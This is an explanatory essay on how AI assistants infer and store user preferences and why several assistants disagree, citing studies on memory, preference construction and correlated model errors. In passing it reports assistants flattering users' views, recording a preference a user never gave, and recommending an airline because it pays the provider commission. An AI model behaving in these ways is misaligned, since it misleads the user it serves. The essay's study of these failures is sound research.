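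Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can determine a person's rewards up to a constant, which does not affect choices. In the flight example, Mara's own bookings during the strike would show how much she minds being late. Skalse and colleagues add that combining data sources can help if each leaves different things uncertain. They also found that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. If someone always picks A over B, we learn only which they prefer, but if they pick A 73% of the time, we can use the softmax rule to infer something about how strongly they prefer it.

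Another option is to model the decision-making in more detail. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game. It estimates their preferences together with habits such as repeating the last move, looking only one step ahead and making occasional random errors. Uncertainty about the habits carries over into the estimated preferences. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the paper specifies the possible habits in advance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers people who are still finding out what they like. On that view, Mara's first few bookings would be weaker evidence than her later ones.

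The assumptions may need to be very accurate. One of them is the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward because it comes later. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a program that is even slightly wrong about this rate can infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case, and the paper does not show that it is common. But if two companies assume slightly different discount rates, identical data do not guarantee similar conclusions.

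### One sentence, two models

Most assistants store sentences about a user rather than numerical utilities. If Mara's record reads "fine with early flights if the meeting matters", two assistants that share the record still have to determine whether Monday's meeting matters, and their language models may produce different answers.

In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested how much models agree when they read the same record. The paper cites two earlier studies as signs that moving memory between models causes problems, although neither study measured how models read facts about a user.

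*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory made up of problem-solving notes, which language models wrote after working through maths and programming tasks. The researchers gave two small models either their own notes or notes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.2% without notes, 60.0% with its own and 50.6% with the larger model's. Llama-3-8B scored 27.4%, 29.2% and 18.8% in the same three conditions.

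The full results are more mixed. The two small models took four tests each. They scored lower with the larger model's notes than with their own in seven of the eight comparisons, but lower than with no notes in only five. To fix this, the researchers compared different models' attempts at the same problem and kept the lessons that separated good attempts from bad ones. That raised the maths scores to 67.0% and 42.4%. A record about Mara's flights has no such attempts to compare, but it contains a fact about her rather than advice on how to reason, so it may well transfer more easily.

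In *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model changes partway through a long conversation. Their system, ARPM, keeps its memory outside the model. Over 183 rounds, they switched between ten models and periodically cleared the context window, so each new model had to continue from the shared memory. They also added 5.1 million characters of irrelevant text from novels to the knowledge base.

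The models took turns in the same conversation. Most of the general-purpose ones continued it smoothly and could still place events in time, such as a meal of wontons the day before. The early ones mostly scored between 82 and 93 for reasonableness. The score then fell to 36 for Qwen2.5-7B, rose to 68 for Qwen3-8B and 91 for LongCat-Flash, and fell to 24 for MiniMAX-M2-Her, a model built for role play. The two lowest-scoring models often failed to follow the required output format, so their scores do not necessarily mean that they misread the memory. Later models also had to continue a conversation that earlier ones had already damaged. The study mainly measured whether the assistant kept the same personality, including its tone and how it addressed the user.

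### Rewriting the record

Vadnere and Lonarkar's idea is to resolve ambiguity once, when a program stores a record, so that each model doesn't have to resolve it separately later. Their process, memory canonicalization, has seven steps:

1. A simple parser finds names and dates and works out expressions such as "last month".
2. A language model looks for unclear conditions and for emotion that the text only implies.
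3. It rewrites the record as explicit statements and separates unrelated facts.
4. It adds labels for the type of emotion, its intensity from 0 to 1, and its topic.
5. Other checks confirm that the new statements follow from the original, that nothing is missing, and that the emotion labels are plausible.
6. The program compares the result with existing records and marks any that conflict or are out of date.
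7. It stores both the original and the new version.

In one example, a record mentions both that a user's dog has died and that the user is happy to move a Tuesday appointment. The process would split it into two records, one labelled strongly negative and the other neutral.

This is meant to make models agree, but they could agree on a mistake. If the rewriting model interprets "if the meeting matters" as "for client meetings", every assistant will use that reading, even if Mara meant something else. Vadnere and Lonarkar acknowledge this trade-off and keep the original text so that someone can check it.

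The pilot used 176 artificial records, generated from templates, covering facts, events, preferences and tasks. Each record had three versions: the raw text, a rewrite that removed ambiguity, and a rewrite that removed ambiguity and also stated the emotion. All three were ordinary prose, so differences in format could not explain the results. Three models from different families answered two questions about each version.

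To score factual agreement, the researchers used *entailment*. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Book nothing before nine" entails "don't book the 6:10", but not the other way round. They extracted the claims from each answer, compared every pair of models in both directions, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. For records with emotional content, they separately scored how similarly the answers handled the type, intensity and topic of the emotion.

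| Version of the record | Factual agreement (172 records) | Emotional agreement (86 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.730 | 0.682 |
| Rewritten | 0.739 | 0.700 |
| Rewritten, with emotion stated | 0.735 | 0.732 |

Four records dropped out because too many model calls failed. The pilot's score measured something broader than conflict. If one answer mentions a detail and the other leaves it out, the second does not entail the first, so the score falls even though both could be true. The score of 0.73 on raw records therefore does not mean that the models contradicted each other 27% of the time.

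Rewriting barely changed factual agreement. Emotional agreement rose by 0.050 from the raw version to the full one, with a p-value of 0.010, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if rewriting had no effect. But this was one of six tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. The standard corrections for multiple tests required the smallest p-value to be below 0.0083, so none of the six results was significant. The rewriting model, the judges and one of the models under test also came from the same family, which may have inflated agreement on the rewritten versions.

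### Disagreement with itself

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Vadnere and Lonarkar did not measure how often each model's repeated answers agreed, so the 0.73 is hard to interpret. If each model's repeated answers also scored 0.73, changing models would have added no disagreement. If they scored 0.95, most of the disagreement would come from differences between the models.

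*Setoka* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents understand a user from personal data, includes repeated runs of this kind. Scores for different users were close together within each combination of memory system and language model, but average scores differed substantially between combinations. This suggests that the differences between systems are larger than chance would produce. However, the benchmark scores answer quality, and two systems with different scores may still agree on many questions.

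Vadnere and Lonarkar offer two explanations for the lack of a factual effect, one of which is that the pilot may have been too small. They observed a difference of 0.009, but estimate that the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. They estimate that detecting an effect as small as the one they observed would take 10 to 15 times as many records. Even if that effect is real, it is too small to help Mara much.

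Alternatively, differences in the models' training and in how they generate answers may cause more of the disagreement than ambiguous wording does. Rewriting a record changes neither, so two assistants could share an unambiguous record about Mara and still book her different flights. A larger study that also asked each model the same question several times could help separate these explanations.

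## Conflicts that have no single right answer

If Mara's assistants pooled all their records and interpreted each one in the same way, some of their disagreements would end because one record was wrong or out of date. LangMem's note that a user prefers author-narrated audiobooks was wrong from the start, since the user had never agreed to it. A message from Mara asking for nothing before ten from now on makes an older record about early meetings out of date. Both cases have a right answer that a program with the full history could find.

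Other disagreements would remain even if every record were accurate. Suppose Mara likes early starts on working days and avoids mornings on her days off. If she types "Find me a flight to Porto next month" without giving a reason for the trip, her records can't show whether a dawn departure would suit her. Deleting either record would lose something true about her.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark for disagreements like this. The paper compares it with seven earlier benchmarks of conflicting information, none of which included genuinely ambiguous cases. TANGLE's 541 cases involve 40 invented people and fall into three kinds.

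### Context, change and sources

In a *context-partitioned conflict*, records give incompatible values for the same user preference, and each value holds in one set of contexts and no others. The sets don't overlap, and the request doesn't reveal the current context. For Mara, one set is working days and the other is days off, and the Porto trip could fall in either.

The dividing line can be hard to spot. One of the invented people, a seasonal firefighter called Greg, usually avoids alcohol from Sunday to Thursday and drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays. But he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and refused on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he has to work the next day. An assistant that recorded a weekday rule would usually be right, but would give bad advice on the Friday before an early shift.

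In a *behaviour-oscillation conflict*, the records come from different times, and the person's behaviour never settles. The missing information is the person's current phase, such as adopting a habit, struggling with it, abandoning it or trying again. Suppose Mara sets a six o'clock alarm to go running, gives up after three weeks, tries again a month later and lasts ten days. She has now set the alarm a third time and asked her home assistant to help sort out her mornings. Her latest record is accurate but a poor guide to what she will be doing in a fortnight.

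In a *source-contradiction conflict*, two or more sources give different values for the same thing, it is unclear which is more reliable, and the request doesn't specify which has authority. Suppose Mara asks the travel program to book the 9:30 flight to Lisbon on the company account. The company's written policy allows only the cheapest fare, but Mara says her manager approved an exception.

Yang and colleagues describe conflicts in personal memory as arising without any record being false. That description fits context and oscillation conflicts better than source conflicts. Mara's manager, for example, either approved the exception or didn't. In one of the benchmark's cases, two bank employees tell a shop owner that she has a business account, but a printed summary from her accountant classifies it as personal. A written statement from the bank could settle this. In 15 of the 227 source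 cases, a record is wrong because it attributes information to the wrong person or organisation. Many source conflicts therefore have a right answer, but the assistant doesn't yet have enough evidence to identify it.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

In context and oscillation conflicts, Mara is still assumed to have a definite preference in each situation or phase. But *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), which reviews more than two decades of experiments, concludes that people often have no definite preference until they are asked, and construct one while answering.

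One of those experiments took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between paired bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

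Slovic favours the explanation that people focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price and give more weight to the odds when they choose. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments tried to make the reversals disappear. They eventually succeeded, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

One assistant might show Mara two flights and record which she picks, while another asks the most she would pay for each. Their records could suggest that she prefers different flights, even though both assistants recorded her answers correctly.

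The options on offer also affect what people choose. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked one group to choose between Minolta cameras costing $169.99 and $239.99, and the group split evenly. A second group could also choose a $469.99 model, and 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Adding the expensive model cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half. If each person placed a fixed value on each camera, the expensive model should have drawn customers mainly from the middle one, which it resembles more.

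Later work supports the general finding. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combines 142 experimental observations and finds that people reliably favour middle options, although the strength of the effect varies greatly with study design. *Where are the context effects?*, which covers 29,538 observations from 23 papers, finds that adding an option reliably changes the relative popularity of the others.

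Earlier choices can also affect later ones. In another experiment by Simonson and Tversky, one group first chose between computers for which extra memory was expensive, and a second group chose between computers for which it was cheap. Everyone then chose from the same computers, with memory at a price in between. The model with more memory won 52% of choices in the first group and 18% in the second. If one travel program has been showing Mara expensive upgrades and another has been showing her cheap ones, they may form different estimates of how much she values comfort.

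*Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) models these results by treating an option's value as the sum of two parts, one reflecting options the person saw earlier and the other reflecting comparisons with the rest of the current set. Yang and colleagues cite this paper in support of context-partitioned conflicts, but "context" in the 1993 model means the current and earlier options, while in TANGLE it means circumstances such as who is present or what happens tomorrow. A record that Mara prefers the 9:30 "on work trips" could therefore have the right scope in TANGLE's sense even if her preference also depends on which other flights she saw.

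Preferences can also shift temporarily while a person is making a choice. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had students rate features of a job, such as the commute and the salary, before, during and after a choice between two offers. At the moment of decision, their ratings shifted to favour the job they were choosing. In a study of 28 students, ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to their earlier level a week later, and a second study of 82 students found that this could happen within 15 minutes. But in the first study, the importance students gave to the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.8 after a week. An assistant that saves a preference just as Mara makes a booking may be recording a temporary shift.

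### Some preferences last

Simonson later argued that researchers had gone too far. *The Synthesis of Preference* summarises the argument that experiments often used methods that maximised the effects, and that "inherent" preferences, which do not depend on the choice at hand, are common and important. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) answers that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear. Both sides therefore accept that some preferences last, but an assistant has the harder problem of telling which ones do.

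The best evidence here is about people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about attitudes to risk, 0.60 for questions about how often people do risky things, and 0.25 for behaviour in tasks such as lotteries.

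An assistant may observe months of bookings or alarms, which are unlike a lottery task and probably closer to the questions about how often people do something. These results therefore may not favour stated preferences over inferred ones. The reliability of the frequency questions ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking, so an assistant could rely on some habits much more than others. The different kinds of measure also agreed little with each other, so two assistants that used different measures could disagree even if both measures were fairly stable.

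### How well models cope

Each TANGLE case contains eight to eleven records that are mostly about the conflict, six unrelated records from the same area of life, and an ordinary request that leaves out the deciding information. Yang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. In the oracle track, the model received all the records. In the pipeline track, a memory system first had to extract them from months of simulated conversation, which averaged 64.5 sessions per person.

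Since no single answer is correct, two other models scored how each response handled the conflict. They gave up to four points for each of five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the records. Even with all the records, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20.

| Kind of conflict | Cases | Missing information | Score out of 20 (GPT-5.4 as judge) | Score out of 20 (Claude Opus 4.7 as judge) |
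|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 193 | The current situation | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Sources | 227 | Which source to trust | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Oscillation | 121 | The current phase | 10.8 | 10.1 |

The models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it. All five scored lowest on asking for the missing information. The gap was widest for oscillation, where responses averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but about 0.7 for asking. Their confidence scores averaged between 0.65 and 1.03, depending on the judge. In one case, a retired accountant called Ethan logs every expense for three weeks and gives up, tries again for two weeks and gives up, then lasts about ten days. A good response would point out the pattern and ask what makes logging such a burden, rather than tell him to set up budget categories and log every purchase.

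The scoring may exaggerate how badly the models handled context conflicts. Suppose an assistant told Mara to take the 6:10 if the Porto trip is for work and the 9:30 if it's a holiday. That answer could earn full marks for confidence but none for asking, although Mara might find it more useful than a question. This objection does not explain the low confidence scores on oscillation, where models often recounted failed attempts and then recommended another without much doubt.

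In the pipeline track, many problems arose before the model received the request. Letta, a memory system, preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases, compared with 69% for Mem0, 47% for A-mem and 46% for MemOS. The others often kept useful facts but lost the connections between them. In one case, some systems kept a man's current preference for walking alone without tracking it, but not all of his earlier phases of using a shared app and a log on the fridge. When the complete conflict was preserved, responses identified and explained it about equally well regardless of which memory system had stored it.

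### Why fixed rules fail

A *resolver* is the part of a system that turns conflicting records into an answer, a question or an abstention. The simplest resolver follows a fixed rule. Yang and colleagues tested one such resolver for each kind of conflict, and each failed for a different reason.

Using the latest record ignores the possibility that the person will soon change back. It would give Mara another six o'clock alarm, although her last two attempts failed. A majority vote measures how often a situation has come up, which is weak evidence of whether it applies now. If Mara talks to her work assistant more than her home assistant, "likes early starts" may win just because it has more records. The vote was often close in TANGLE, with a tie in 28% of context cases and a margin of at most one record in 71.5%.

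Always trusting the same type of source fails because any type can be wrong. In one case, a clinic record says a girl must not have ibuprofen. Her mother says the pediatrician recommended it, and suspects the clinic mixed the girl's record with that of a patient with a similar name. Always trusting official records could preserve a filing error, but always trusting the mother could lead to a dangerous dose. The safe response is to recommend checking with the pediatrician before anyone changes the medication.

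Each rule always commits to one answer, and TANGLE contains only cases in which committing is unjustified, so these tests don't show that the rules are useless. Using the latest record would often work when Mara has changed her mind. But it is hard to tell when committing is justified, and the wording of the records is a poor guide. A program that looked for opposing words in the records detected only 18% of the conflicts.

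The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy, has the same language model work in two stages. In the first, it notes what is uncertain and what information is missing, then chooses one of six actions:

- commit to one answer;
- give advice that depends on the missing information;
- ask the user;
- recommend checking a source;
- postpone the decision;
- suggest a trial that is easy to reverse.

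Nobody tells the model which kind of conflict it faces. Its instructions are to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. In the second stage, it writes a response that carries out the chosen action.

The researchers tested the policy on three models that had all the records, and GPT-5.4 judged the results. Confidence scores improved for all three. Claude Sonnet 5 gained most on oscillation and source conflicts. It suggested a reversible trial in 68% of oscillation cases, gave conditional advice in 52% of context cases and recommended checking in 74% of source cases. GPT-4o also improved at asking questions and staying faithful to the records, but oscillation remained its weakest area. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved little overall because its answers covered less of the information relevant to the decision. It still committed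 to one answer in 37% of oscillation cases and 40% of source cases.

### From one assistant to several

TANGLE tests a single assistant that holds conflicting records, whereas each of Mara's assistants may hold only one side. The three kinds of conflict still apply, because their definitions don't depend on where the records are, but the scores don't carry over as directly. The closest comparison is the pipeline cases in which a memory system lost part of the conflict. Models noticed and explained those conflicts less well, and a model with only one source's claim could give a coherent recommendation but had nothing to compare the claim with. Mara's travel program is in much the same position when it books the 6:10. Separate assistants would therefore probably do worse than TANGLE's scores suggest, although nobody has tested this with TANGLE.

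Pooling the assistants' records would bring together both sides of the conflict, but it would also add irrelevant records. In a test on 60 cases, adding six unrelated records from the same area of life lowered the average score from 13.3 to 12.6 as scored by GPT-5.4, and from 13.4 to 12.5 as scored by Claude Opus 4.7. Three complete user models would contain far more than six unrelated records.

Having several assistants can provide clues that a single memory lacks. If the record about early starts came from the work assistant, it may apply only to work. If Mara began using one assistant during a running phase and another after she had given up, the dates on their records could reveal the cycle. For source conflicts, a resolver could learn from experience how far to trust each assistant. Some people also deliberately show different sides of themselves to different assistants, and may not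 want anyone to combine the records.

### Preferences about the assistant itself

Asking Mara about every conflict would soon annoy her, and how often she wants to be asked is itself a preference that can vary with context. She might want the work assistant to move meetings without checking but insist on approving any message to her family. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that covers 14 preferences of this kind, including tone, length, how much reasoning to show and when to act without approval.

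Four simulated users each had 99 sessions with an assistant over four simulated months. The users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and places changed. They revealed their preferences by reacting to what the assistant did, and each changed five preferences after something went wrong. At the end, the assistant had to choose the right setting for each preference in work and personal tasks. The researchers tested each of four language models with four types of memory, with no memory, and with the correct setting supplied.

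| Memory | Correct setting chosen | Correct in both contexts, where they differ | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| One file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would give 45.2% in the first column, so the three systems that search their memory gained almost nothing from months of experience. Their searches usually returned what had happened in earlier tasks but not how the user wanted to be helped. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. All four memories contained the objection, but only the file supplied it to the model when it was relevant, and the models using the other three chose to send more unprompted messages.

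The file helped assistants track changes in a user's preferences, but not differences between contexts. One user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, but wanted several topics organised together at work. The file recorded the personal request as a general rule, and on three of the four models the assistant applied it at work in every run. Assistants using the file carried one context's setting over to the other in 27% of the pairs where the work and personal settings differed.

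Unlike the cases in TANGLE, these conflicts have a right answer, because each task belongs to either work or personal life. The file no longer showed which of the two the record applied to, so a compatible pair of preferences led to an error. The percentages come from only four simulated users, so the exact figures may not hold for other people.

Li and colleagues found five settings that models often chose correctly but failed to carry out, including keeping answers short, hiding the reasoning and asking for information step by step. Only 60% of responses for these settings followed them well, compared with 95% for the other settings. One assistant correctly chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section giving three reasons for its answer. So if Mara asked two assistants to stop explaining themselves, both could store the request accurately, but only one might stop.

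## What disagreement reveals about misalignment, and what agreement does not

Suppose Mara's work assistant and home assistant each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about her, such as whether she would pay €20 more to leave after nine on a working day. They disagree on 30. If every question has one right answer, one assistant is wrong each time they disagree, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, an average of at least 15 each.

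The general rule is:

**error rate of one assistant + error rate of the other ≥ disagreement rate**

Two assistants that disagree on 30% of questions therefore have an average error rate of at least 15%, which we can work out without knowing the right answers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes using this kind of reasoning as an alarm for language models that grade other models' work. If Mara wants both assistants to be right at least 90% of the time, a disagreement rate above 20% proves that at least one falls short. It doesn't show which one, since the work assistant could have made all the mistakes.

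An assistant is misaligned with Mara when it acts on something other than what she wants, and a wrong user model is one possible cause. The rule can therefore detect misalignment but not its cause, because a wrong answer could come from a bad guess or from a company's wish to sell her something.

### Mara's records and the three premises

The rule assumes that both assistants answered the same question, with the same scope, and that the question has one right answer. Mara's records give reason to doubt each assumption.

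The travel program's record, "takes the cheapest flight, whatever the hour", describes what she chose at certain fares, while the work assistant's record describes what she likes. If the travel program picks the 6:10 flight because it is €40 cheaper, and another assistant picks the 9:30 because it assumes equal fares, they have answered different questions and both may be right. A fair comparison would give both assistants the fares.

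Whether Mara likes early starts may depend on the day, which the question doesn't specify. If someone asks about working days and the home assistant still answers no because of her weekend alarms, its answer contradicts the work assistant's yes. Making the question more specific can therefore resolve an apparent conflict or turn it into evidence of a mistake.

Even a precise question has no single right answer if Mara forms her view only when someone asks.

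These failures weaken the bound. If 18 of the 30 disagreements fail one of the premises and all 70 agreements meet them, 82 questions remain, 12 of them disagreements, so the average error rate is at least 7.3%. An "I don't know" should be counted separately, because it isn't incompatible with any answer. Someone who asks only about topics on which the records clash will find a high disagreement rate, but that rate is weak evidence of how often the assistants are wrong in ordinary use.

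### The errors that agreement hides

For yes-or-no questions there is an exact version of the rule:

**average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of questions both get wrong**

If a question has only two possible answers and two assistants disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong, so comparing their answers reveals how often they disagree but not how often they are both wrong. Suppose Mara's two assistants answer 100 such questions, disagree on 30, and are both wrong on another 20. Their average error rate is 35%, but the comparison shows only that it is at least 15%.

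Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes an asymmetry between disagreement and agreement. If two experts disagree, they cannot both be perfect, but complete agreement rules out nothing, because both could have every answer right or every answer wrong.

Stronger assumptions give a better estimate. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) considers two models produced independently by the same training process. If each gets a given question wrong with probability e, they disagree on it with probability 2e(1 − e). Averaged over all questions, a disagreement rate of 30% then implies an error rate of at least 18.4%. The extra 3.4 points are mistakes the models would share by chance. But the true error rate can be far higher if the models often make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, both give one fixed answer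 to every question, so they never disagree.

In practice, models with similar training share many errors. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) compares pairs of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. In theory, the two networks could disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate, but the measured disagreement rate was very close to the error rate itself. On yes-or-no questions, that would mean that each network shares about half of its mistakes with the other. Mara's assistants come from different companies, so the same ratio may not apply to them.

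### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have tried combining several reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and the researchers hoped that different reward models would make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that these ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because sometimes all the reward models made similar errors.

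Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of this, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

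Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, which is closer to forming a view of a person. They simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models' agreement about them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

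A study of more recent models helps estimate how much their agreement is worth as evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

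Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, and an answer they agreed on would be right about 99% of the time. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5% of pairs, and an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time. The second judge's agreement is still useful, but it raises confidence from 92% to only 95%, not 99%.

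Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

**effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)**

For these three judges, the effective number is about 1.4. Ten judgements from five smaller models, each used with two prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68%.

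Adding more assistants can't help with a question that all of them get wrong, because neither choosing between their answers nor taking a vote can produce a right answer that none of them gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. The estimate is rough with just 17 such problems, but the gap shows that comparing assistants two at a time can understate how often they all fail.

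Maths problems have definite answers, whereas an assistant often has to predict what someone will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for people. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the human figures come from other research and because an unexpected outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

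An assistant also has to decide which parts of a conversation matter. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), people and models each picked sentences from documents. In a typical document, where each picked 14 of 70 sentences, two readers had 4.1 in common and two models had 8.7. Adjusted for sentence position and length, agreement between two models from 2024 was 1.4 times that between two readers, and agreement between two models from 2026 was 4.4 times. The newer models also agreed with readers more than the older models did, but no more than readers agreed with each other.

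Newer assistants might therefore notice the same remarks and overlook the same ones. But the products in ForgetMeNot stored very different amounts about the same people, so the software around the models still makes a large difference. Two assistants can store very different records about Mara and still make the same mistake when neither has a relevant record and both have to guess.

### Guessing the average person

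One way to guess is to assume that a person resembles others of the same age, education or occupation. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions from a demographic profile. For five of them, the profile improved the average correlation between predicted and real answers by 0.03 to 0.27.

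The researchers then calculated the median answer to each question within each demographic group. For each model, they counted the people whose predicted answers were closer to their group's medians than their real answers were. This would have been true of about 50% of people if the predictions had varied as much as real answers do within a group. It was true of 81% with GPT-5.1, 83% with Qwen2.5-72B and 28% with Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of the seven models.

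Predicting something near the average is sensible when a profile is the only evidence, but it makes agreement between assistants uninformative. Suppose 70% of people with Mara's age and job would pay for a later flight. Two assistants that know only her age and job will both predict that she would pay. They will make the same prediction for everyone in the group and be wrong about the same 30%. This is the extreme case of the exact rule above, in which all the errors are in the hidden part.

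Even with no profile, the seven models gave similar survey answers, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.93. Assistants from different companies may therefore start with much the same assumptions about a new user. MirageBench found stereotyped claims in the answers of all twelve models it tested, and these stereotypes could add to the errors the models share.

Conversation reduced the pull towards the average. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, the share of people whose predicted answers were closer to the group's middle fell from 66% to 44%, averaged over the models. With 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also moved significantly away from the group average. But for most models, predictions from simulated conversations matched people's real answers slightly less well than those from profiles.

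### Four causes of a conflict

Two assistants can conflict for at least four reasons, so counting disagreements can't explain them. Changing the test affects conflicts differently depending on their cause.

| Cause | Example | What to try | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake about the person | The home assistant applies Mara's weekend alarms to working days | Give both assistants the same day, task and evidence | One answer still conflicts with what Mara wants in that situation |
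| Fitting adaptation to a role | The work assistant suggests an 8:00 meeting and the home assistant a late delivery | Ask both about the same task in the same setting | Their answers now match |
| Reflecting the user's views | Mara says she copes well on five hours' sleep, and the assistant agrees despite her alarm log | Keep the facts but reverse the opinion she expresses | The answer reverses too |
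| The provider's interest | The travel program records that she "prefers" an airline that pays it commission | Keep fares and times but change which airline pays | The recommendation follows the commission |

Adaptation to a role is the only one of the four that involves no misalignment. If Mara wants brief answers at work and a chat at home, assistants that behaved identically would serve her worse. But an assistant can also carry a record into a role where it doesn't belong. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a memory from one part of a person's life inappropriately influenced an unrelated task. Across four memory systems, this happened in 1.5% to 2% of tests with GPT-5.1 and 29.5% to 38% with Gemini 3 Pro. The same record could therefore influence an unrelated task in one assistant but not in another.

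The causes can also overlap. The travel program might wrongly infer that Mara likes an airline and keep the record because the airline pays commission. Comparing many users would help, since unrelated mistakes should favour different airlines. But a stereotype can cause many errors that favour the same airline, so a tester would still need to change the commission and see whether the recommendations changed.

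### Answers that follow the user

Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for agreeing with a user too much or reflecting the user's views too much. It matters more when Mara asks whether she treated a colleague fairly, since she could be wrong, than it does for questions about her tastes, on which her own view is usually the best evidence.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how much an assistant's information about a user affects its sycophancy in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study from MIT and Penn State. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong every time. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that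 the person had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that a language model had written from those conversations. The researchers also tried unrelated artificial conversations of similar length.

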